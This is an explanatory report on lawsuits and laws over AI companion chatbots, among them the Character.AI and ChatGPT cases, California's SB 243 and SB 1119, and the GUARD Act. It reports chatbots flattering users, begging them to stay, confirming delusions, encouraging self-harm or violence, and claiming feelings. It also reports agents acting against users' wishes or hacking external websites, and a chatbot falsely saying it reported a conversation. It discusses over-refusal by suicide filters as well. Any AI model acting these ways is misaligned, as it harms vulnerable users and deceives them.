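Goldman also argues that an app can't be defective for lacking an age check if the Constitution forbids the government to require one. In June 2025, a month after the Garcia ruling, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. The decision weakens his argument when an app offers sexual role-play, though not necessarily when it helps with homework.

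### Whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US constitution limits the government's power to restrict or punish speech. Since 1964 courts have also applied it to damages awards in private lawsuits, because a court orders the payment and courts are part of the government. According to the Free Speech Center, Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive what its characters wrote, and that a contrary ruling could have a "chilling effect" on the industry. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, supported the company. The First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

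Garcia replied that a chatbot's output is "probabilistic computations", not speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. This is her weakest argument. A law that stopped chatbots from criticising the governor would clearly threaten free speech, even though software computed every word. Goldman thinks strings of words are indisputably speech, and that the only sensible question for a court is who the speaker is.

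Even if a chatbot's output is speech, a court may still be able to award damages for it, as it can when a doctor tells a patient to take ten times the right dose or a swindler lies to a victim. Garcia argued that speech which furthers harmful conduct is not protected. She added that even restrictions on protected output would face only intermediate scrutiny, which allows the government to restrict speech for an important purpose if it does not restrict much more than it needs to. She also said that checking ages or filtering obscene material would not interfere with any protected speech.

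Two suits instead accuse OpenAI of practising a profession without a licence. The complaint on behalf of Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT practised psychology, and the parents of the Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that it practised medicine. Both suits seek to hold ChatGPT to rules that already govern what professionals tell their patients.

The speech defence is harder to assess in the suits over violence. American law protects advocacy of violence unless it is intended to provoke immediate lawless action and is likely to do so. A chatbot that helps someone plan an attack over several weeks would rarely fall under that exception, and it may have no intentions at all. But courts have treated detailed practical help differently. In 1997 a federal appeals court let a suit proceed against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, although the publisher had conceded, for purposes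 of the case, that it meant to assist criminals.

The widow of a man killed by a gunman at Florida State says that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360. The outcome may depend largely on whether ChatGPT gave the gunman facts he could have found in any library or, as she alleges, helped him apply them to his plan. OpenAI says it is not liable for his crimes.

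### Whether Section 230 applies

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 to protect websites that carry other people's posts. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a Reddit user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Reddit.

A chatbot company might argue that its replies also come from other people, since the model was trained on their writing and the user supplied the prompt. But Section 230 does not protect anyone even partly responsible for creating the information. ChatGPT generated the message telling Allan Brooks that it had reported his conversation to OpenAI, rather than passing on someone else's post. The defence would be stronger if a chatbot had only quoted a web page.

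National Law Review expects AI companies to invoke Section 230 as a defense anyway, and notes that plaintiffs suing social media companies have increasingly focused on design features to avoid it. Judge Conway's ruling did not address Section 230.

The defence is also hard to combine with a free speech argument, because a company that claims the replies as its own speech comes close to admitting that nobody else provided them. Goldman points out that Character.AI avoided this problem by relying on its users' right to receive speech, which let it say nothing about who the publisher was. He thinks that choice gave up some of its best First Amendment arguments.

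### Users who broke the rules

A company can also blame the user for breaking its terms of use, for example by lying about their age or bypassing a safeguard. OpenAI makes a related argument when it says that Adam Raine "misused" ChatGPT.

There are several replies. American law generally lets minors withdraw from contracts, and Garcia withdrew from any agreement her son had made with Character.AI. A contract also does not bind people who never accepted it, such as Soelberg's mother or the victims of a shooting. Manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, which is why cars have seat belts for drivers who speed.

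Misuse can still reduce what a company pays, though it is a weaker argument for denying compensation altogether. If a California jury put a family's loss at $10 million and found the user 40% at fault and the company 60%, the company would owe $6 million.

### What the Garcia ruling left open

In May 2025, Judge Conway ruled on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a valid claim, so she made no findings about what Character.AI or its chatbot did.

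Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", which left the question open. Character.AI had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but she thought it had not explained how they were alike. The Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas through devices such as plot and dialogue. Conway also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion that if a company leaves content decisions to a language model, there may be no human choice of message to protect.

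She did accept that Character.AI could assert its users' rights. She cited a precedent that let a beer seller argue for the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying the beer.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims continue, but she still had a lot to prove.

| Claim | Ruling in May 2025 | What Garcia still had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Defective product | Could proceed, for the app's design but not the ideas in it | The design was defective and caused the death |
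| Negligence | Could proceed | The company was careless and this caused the death |
| Failure to warn | Could proceed | A warning would have led her to keep her son off the app |
| Breach of a law on simulated sex with minors | Could proceed | The written role-play counted as simulated sexual activity |
| Deceptive trade practices | Could proceed, over characters that claimed to be real | The deception harmed her son |
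| Unjust enrichment | Could proceed | It was unfair for the defendants to keep the benefit of his fees and data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | |

Conway dismissed the last claim because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and was directed at Setzer rather than his mother.

The ruling also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's model began at Google, that Google supplied the computing power it needed, and that Google's researchers had warned of the dangers. Google denied supplying any part of the product or knowing of any wrongdoing. Conway held that, if the allegations were true, Google could be liable as a component maker and for knowingly helping Character.AI do wrong.

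Goldman worries that this could make any company that licenses its model strictly liable for whatever other firms build with it. That would be a good reason not to license models. But Garcia alleged that Google was much more closely involved than an ordinary licensor, including by providing computing services tailored to Character.AI's needs. Goldman adds that Google might later have shown that someone had fixed the early problems. Fortune (2025) reports that the estate of Soelberg's mother has similarly sued Microsoft along with its business partner, OpenAI.

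Character.AI wanted to appeal on the speech question without waiting for a trial. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) supported this, arguing that early decisions about a new technology can shape the law for years. Conway refused in July 2025, and the case settled in January 2026 before an appeals court had reviewed her ruling or a jury had heard the evidence. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it. Goldman criticises her for not discussing an Illinois ruling that had rejected, on First Amendment grounds, claims about addiction to the game Roblox.

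### The ChatGPT cases in California

The largest group of suits is in San Francisco. Advocacy groups filed seven of them in November 2025. These allege wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter and negligence, and claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings, according to Fortune (2025). Sam Altman is also a defendant in these seven. On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought them together with the Raine case and four others as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" (JCCP 5431).

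Coordination means one judge manages the cases before trial, so the parties don't argue over the same documents and question the same witnesses twelve times. The lawyers who requested it expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees. Each family keeps its own claim and can still have its own trial. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, from one of the groups behind the suits, welcomes the order as a step towards addressing the harms of OpenAI's products. But the judge, Stephen Murphy, made no finding that ChatGPT was defective, and the title doesn't settle whether it is a product.

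OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the bank acting for the estate of Soelberg's mother opposed it. Murphy's order also paused all twelve cases until a trial judge was assigned. That may explain some of the opposition, since the Raines had sued about ten weeks before the seven lawsuits were filed.

OpenAI then tried to use the coordinated cases to stop a federal suit, Lyons v. OpenAI, brought by the administrator of Soelberg's estate over his suicide. OpenAI argued that the suit duplicated the state case over his mother's death and would waste the courts' resources, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026).

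Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit on 13 April 2026, without deciding whether OpenAI was liable. A federal court may step aside for a similar state case only in exceptional circumstances, and Seeborg doubted that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* explains that whether ChatGPT encouraged violence towards others is a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI might have known about one risk and not the other, so a jury could find it liable for one of the deaths but not both.

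The order requiring OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked was also provisional. Bloomberg Government reported that Judge Harold Kahn issued it at an emergency hearing without deciding whether ChatGPT had harmed the woman who sued.

Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases in October, one of them over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. OpenAI has said of the lawsuits in general that the first filings often leave out important circumstances. On 1 December 2026, KQED wrote that the families did not yet know whether they could hold the company legally responsible.

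### The states' suits

State attorneys general may have an easier case than the families. Consumer protection laws forbid companies from misleading the public. A state can often win by proving that a company made a deceptive claim about safety, without proving that the product caused a particular death. The speech defence is also weaker, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. A company can still argue that its claims were true, or that a word like "safe" is too vague to be false.

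In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent a warning letter to chatbot developers. The letter was not a lawsuit and did not oblige the companies to do anything, but they will find it harder to claim they didn't know about the dangers it described.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, after opening an investigation that he widened to cover possible crimes. In a further filing in September, he asked for a court order to prevent OpenAI from developing its technology, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026). Courts normally grant such an order before trial only if the state is likely to win, money could not repair the harm, and the order would not do more damage than it prevents. The order would also have to be proportionate to the wrong. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, for example, a judge could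 make it correct its claims or fix the chatbot without stopping work on new models.

The eight states that sued on 14 October are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers and large parts of their complaints, but each sued in its own courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' central theory is that OpenAI put up a façade of safety. The states say that OpenAI reassured the public with a non-profit status it has largely abandoned, a broken promise of computing power for safety research, and age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app. They also cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent.

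Some of the claims go beyond personal conversations. The complaints mention bad tax advice and AI agents that act against their users' wishes, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents. A day before the states sued, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

With Florida's case, courts in nine states may have to answer many of the same questions, and they could disagree. OpenAI's publications are likely to matter in all of these cases. The company has acknowledged since August 2025 that its safeguards can fail in long conversations, which helps it defend against the charge that it hid the problem. But the acknowledgment is also evidence that it knew of the danger, and the states can ask why it kept presenting ChatGPT as suitable for a 13-year-old.

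## Which limits to set, and what they cost

A lawsuit can compensate a family after a death, but legislators are trying to prevent such deaths. Their rules also apply to millions of conversations that would have harmed nobody, and adults can fairly ask why the state is involved in theirs.

### Paternalism and impaired judgment

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, against their will, for their own good. Taking Replika away from a contented widower because others think he should see more people would be paternalistic. Stopping Stein-Erik Soelberg from hurting his mother would not have been, because it would have protected her.

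John Stuart Mill opposed paternalism towards adults, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he allowed a passer-by to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the man does not want to fall into the river. Philosophers now call this soft paternalism. It protects people who are too ignorant, deluded or overwhelmed for their choices to be fully their own. Mill rejected hard paternalism, which overrides competent adults who understand the risk. He thought a man who knows the bridge may collapse should be free to cross.

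A chatbot acts like Mill's passer-by when it refuses to confirm a user's belief that he cannot die, but it overrides a competent adult when it refuses to flirt with a 50-year-old woman who has chosen a flirtatious character. Chatbots often can't tell which kind of user they have, and a person who normally thinks clearly may not do so after a week without sleep.

One option is to let people set limits in advance. A woman with bipolar disorder might, while she is well, tell a chatbot to stop at midnight or to contact her sister if she writes all night. The limit is her own choice, even if she resents it when it takes effect. OpenAI's trusted contact feature lets adults make this kind of choice in advance.

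### Whether design already interferes with choice

The argument for letting adults decide how they use chatbots is that they know their own lives better than a legislator does, and that a general rule restricts many people to protect a few. Sam Altman made a similar argument in October 2025. He said that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful to many people without mental health problems, and that the company would relax the restrictions.

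Critics reply that companies have already interfered with users' choices. If an app shows messages begging people not to leave, a rule against those messages helps people leave when they have decided to. The rule also restricts the company rather than the user.

That is a good argument against such tactics, but the measured effects are small. In De Freitas and colleagues' test, chatbots that begged users to stay kept them less than half a minute longer than those that said a neutral goodbye, and in the British trial a warm chatbot only modestly increased interest in AI companionship. Users would lose little if a law banned guilt-tripping, so even weak evidence can justify a ban, but this evidence is far too weak to show that ordinary adults can no longer decide for themselves whether to have an AI companion.

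### California's two laws

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*. It covers any system that gives humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs across many conversations (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). That could include general assistants, though the law exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants.

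Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

An earlier version of the law included independent audits and a ban on reward systems that encourage addictive use, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but the final law has neither. The state's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics and Common Sense Media supported the earlier version, and an industry coalition led by TechNet opposed it. Common Sense Media later withdrew its support over "industry-friendly exemptions", ArcaMax reported, and TechNet remained opposed. The head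 of Headspace, which has its own mental health chatbot, called the law a "reasonable balance" in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept from children any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. Newsom said this might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational bots, according to DLA Piper (2025). He had a point, since nobody can rule out every bad reply from a language model. Newsday reported that the head of Common Sense Media called the veto "deeply disappointing", while the industry had warned that the bill would take away tutoring systems and tools that might detect early signs of dyslexia.

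Newsom signed a compromise, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. The bill, called "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, had passed the legislature by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4. Raine's parents welcomed it as a "much needed step forward", according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. OpenAI, which the Raines are suing, also supported it.

Most of the duties start on 1 July 2027 and apply to users under 18. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. By default, they must switch off memory of earlier conversations and push notifications, and limit children to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing 14 things with a child,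 including:

- claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- flattering the child out of proportion to the context
- telling the child to hide their use of it

*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute is less strict. An operator that finds a credible and imminent threat can either notify a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

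SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special rules for minors. California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, and SB 1119 sets no later date for the deletion. Operators will therefore not have to send minors the three-hourly reminders in the first half of 2027 unless another law requires it.

### New York, Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

New York's companion law protects adults as well as children. Since 5 November 2025, operators have had to tell users they are not communicating with a human, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). They must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours after that. They must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements*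 (2025).

The GUARD Act, the strictest of the main proposals in Congress, would ban AI companions for minors. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), it would also require chatbots to tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials, and would make it a crime for companies to knowingly offer minors companions that solicit sexual content. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026)), but the full Senate had not voted on it by early December. Civil-liberties and privacy groups call the bill's wording overly broad (The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*).

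It has several rivals. In June the House voted 267 to 117 for its own package on children's online safety, which lacks the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then advanced four other proposals, some on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would allow AI companions for children but forbid romantic interactions and require safeguards for parents (News 12, 2026, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*).

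The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began a study of companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information, using a power that it says is for studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. Fifteen months later, it had published no findings, and the study had led to no known action against any of the seven companies.

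The commission has since opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) mentions AI agents that hacked external websites. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the subpoenas that followed in October concerned safety incidents. Companionship therefore doesn't seem to be the investigation's main focus.

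### The European Union and China

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if these techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

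The main ban applies if a system has either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so regulators may not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. But it also describes the techniques as "purposefully" manipulative, and a company could argue that a model that learned to plead from novels did nothing on purpose. The requirement of significant harm will exclude most cases anyway. Keeping someone online for another half a minute would hardly qualify, though telling a paranoid man that his family is plotting against him might.

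Five Chinese government bodies published rules specifically for humanlike chatbots on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July (Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). The rules cover services that simulate a person's personality and communication style and sustain emotional interaction, but they exempt customer service and question-and-answer tools, according to Just Security. An assistant that both answers a user's questions and comforts them could be hard to classify.

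For minors, the Chinese rules forbid content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). The first draft also required a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave, as Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports. Providers can be liable for breaking the final rules, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

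Penalties elsewhere vary widely. The New York figure below comes from AI CERTs, which sells professional certificates, and the GUARD Act figure comes from Particle's *Senate Committee Advances GUARD Act to Restrict AI Chatbots for Minors*.

| Rule | Who can act on a violation | What the company could pay |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Anyone it injures | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
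| California, SB 1119 | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
| California, SB 1119 | Harmed children and their parents | Actual damages |
| New York companion law | State attorney general | $15,000 a day |
| GUARD Act (not yet law) | Federal government | Up to $100,000 |
| EU ban on manipulation | National regulators | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

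If a careless design fault affected 10,000 children, a California prosecutor could seek $50 million. A year of daily penalties in New York would total about $5.5 million, which is a serious sum for the maker of a small companion app but not for OpenAI or Google.

### Reminders and bans on claiming feelings

Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, says in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know a companion is an AI but start reacting to it as if it were human, and that a reminder interrupts this. This is plausible, but none of the studies described here tested it, and the closest evidence is discouraging. Cheng and colleagues' participants were no less susceptible to flattery when they believed an AI had written the replies, and Singh and colleagues cite Chandra and colleagues' simulation as a sign that warnings are not enough.

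A reminder every three hours also reaches few people. According to OpenAI, fewer than 2% of teenagers on ChatGPT use it for that long without a break. These teenagers may most need an interruption, but it comes only after they have been talking for three hours. Reminders have little downside, though, and they help the rare user who is unsure whether they are talking to a person.

Forbidding a chatbot to claim feelings changes the conversation itself. Moore and colleagues found that conversations tended to last longer after such claims, though the claims may not have been the cause. The British trial gives some causal evidence, because its warm versions claimed feelings and produced more attachment than its cold ones. But the warm versions also joked and sought closeness in other ways, so the trial can't show how much banning such claims alone would achieve.

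Companies can at least carry out such a ban. In the SAFE-Teen tests, an instruction that included avoiding romance and discouraging dependence made both kinds of failure much rarer. Adults would lose more than children under a ban. For example, a rule against ever claiming emotion would spoil a story in which the user has asked the chatbot to play a jealous duke. California's ban applies only to children, and a similar rule for adults could exempt fiction that the user has clearly requested.

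### Crisis referrals, breaks and memory

California and New York both require chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. The case for this is strong even without a trial showing that it works, because providing a phone number costs companies almost nothing and some people will call it. But OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, so a referral isn't enough on its own. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companies to report how many referrals they made in the previous year. A high count could mean that a chatbot detects distress well, that it shows the hotline to everyone who mentions death, or that its users are unusually unhappy. The state would learn more if companies also had to report how many users followed the referral, but that would mean tracking people at their most vulnerable.

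OpenAI's figures on break prompts have a similar weakness, because they do not measure how many teenagers would have stopped anyway. California's time limits will be harder to ignore, but they apply to each company separately, so a child who reaches two hours on one company's chatbots can switch to another's. The statute also has no explicit exception for a child in crisis when time runs out.

The case for limiting memory rests partly on OpenAI's finding that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases and partly on the DelusionEval tests, in which safeguards failed more often in long conversations. But the earlier messages in those tests came from the same conversation, and a saved note that a boy has a dog is unlikely to have the same effect.

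Memory can also protect people. A chatbot that doesn't retain last week's message about wanting to die may miss a warning sign in this week's. SB 1119 allows for this because its definition of memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe. It also permits memory for users aged 16 and over if the company has effective controls to keep its safeguards from gradually weakening. These exceptions are more sensible than a complete ban, but the safety exception means storing the most sensitive things a child has said while discarding harmless details.

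### Ending conversations, audits and incident reports

None of these laws expressly requires a chatbot to end a dangerous conversation, although some companies let theirs do so. Ending the conversation stops the chatbot from adding to a delusion or a violent plan, but nobody has shown that the user is better off afterwards. A user who has been talking to it every night may be left alone with their beliefs or move to a less careful service. The experiment that Do and colleagues cite, in which a warning reduced people's sense of loss, suggests that a chatbot should at least warn the user before it stops and point them to someone else to talk to. If a user is planning suicide, continuing the conversation without helping with the plan may be safer than ending it.

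Audits can reveal whether the other limits work, though they do not change any particular reply. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT, it found that parental alerts were missing, which a parent would not have expected from OpenAI's announcements. SB 1119 requires companies to have an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before release for products launched after that date, and another every two years. Auditors must describe how companies tested their protective measures. Prosecutors can obtain the full report only for cause and only through the attorney general, and the public gets a high-level summary.

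Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from compulsory audits until 2032. That probably covers most companion apps, including Character.AI, whose app and brand sold for a little over $32 million. The exemption saves small firms money, but some of the worst behaviour in the studies came from them. Requiring a cheaper audit for these firms, limited to a few hundred standard conversations with simulated children, would leave a smaller gap in oversight.

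The law also requires companies to accept incident reports from the public, and the attorney general must set up a complaints system by 2028. Such reports can quickly reveal a new kind of failure, as complaints did within days of the GPT-4o update, but they cannot show how common it is.

### The support that restrictions could take away

Some people would lose help if companies responded to these rules by refusing to discuss mental health. The best evidence comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College developed. They randomly assigned 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. The users spent an average of more than six hours with it.

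| Symptoms | Average fall with Therabot | Average fall on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Anxiety | 2.3 points | 0.1 points |
| Eating disorders | 9.8 points | 1.7 points |

The scales differ, so figures can be compared only within a row. Four weeks later, depression scores had fallen by a total of 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2 points in the waiting-list group, so the benefit had lasted.

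This is a substantial result, but it does not show that ChatGPT or Replika would have the same effect. The researchers built Therabot on established methods of therapy, and staff watched the conversations and could step in. A waiting list is also an easy comparison, since people on it know they are not being treated. The trial can't show whether Therabot did better than a self-help book or a weekly call from a volunteer, let alone a therapist.

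Evidence that ordinary companion chatbots help people is weaker. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which some Replika users said the chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts, and note that later work added important caveats. These users may be right about themselves, but the study had no comparison group. Still, a regulator who counts only the deaths in lawsuits would overlook anyone these chatbots have helped.

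Illinois has barred companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional since August 2025. California's narrower SB 1119 forbids a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless it is a regulated medical device designed for that purpose. A therapy chatbot could therefore still reach teenagers after a regulator had looked at evidence like Dartmouth's. The law's list of forbidden behaviour also explicitly exempts giving children information about abuse, neglect or bullying.

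The ban on encouraging reliance for emotional support is more likely to cause trouble. Nearly one in five young Americans has asked a chatbot for help when upset. A company that fears a penalty for every affected child may have its chatbot change the subject whenever a teenager says she is sad, which would comply with the law but leave her with less help than before.

### Mistaken refusals, stored records and limits on speech

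As with threats of violence, most alarms about suicide would be false. OpenAI estimates that 1,500 in every million users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. A filter that detected 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and almost 10,000 by mistake. Those flagged by mistake might include a crime novelist, a nurse asking about overdoses and a widow describing her husband's death.

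How much this matters depends on what the chatbot does next. If it adds a crisis number to a normal answer, the novelist loses two seconds. If it refuses to discuss the subject, the nurse may not get information she needs for a patient, and the widow may feel that her grief is unacceptable even to a machine. A company can reasonably show the number on slight suspicion, but should have much stronger grounds for refusing to answer.

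Protecting children also requires information about them. SB 1119 lets companies rely mainly on an age bracket supplied by the user's device or app store, which reveals less than an identity document. It also lets them skip the age check and treat everyone as a child. An app that did so would limit adults to two hours a day until it actually knew they were adults. As a side effect, a law about minors would subject millions of adults to hard paternalism.

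The same law forbids companies to sell what children tell a chatbot, which would have addressed one of the main objections to Character.AI's sale. But after certain self-harm incidents, it requires companies to keep the relevant conversations and the child's account for at least three years. A bereaved family may need those records to learn what happened, though a child who recovers may wish that nobody had them.

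Civil-liberties groups also worry about speech and about who decides for a family. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) explains why the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes another federal bill. Lecher reports that the foundation also urged Newsom to veto a separate California bill on social media, saying it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". A ban on AI companions for all minors is open to the same objection, because it treats a 17-year-old writing a fantasy story like a 9-year-old in a simulated romance.

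American courts usually accept a requirement to state a plain fact, such as that a chatbot is not human, more readily than a ban on particular content. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It has not ruled on whether chatbots' replies receive the same protection. If they do, the rule against praise "disproportionate to the context" may be the most open to challenge. A teacher and a grandmother would disagree about how much praise is disproportionate for a ten-year-old's poem, and a company facing a $5,000 penalty would have a reason to make its chatbot colder than either. A rule that bars chatbots from telling children to hide their chats from their parents is much easier to follow, and children would lose nothing of value by it.
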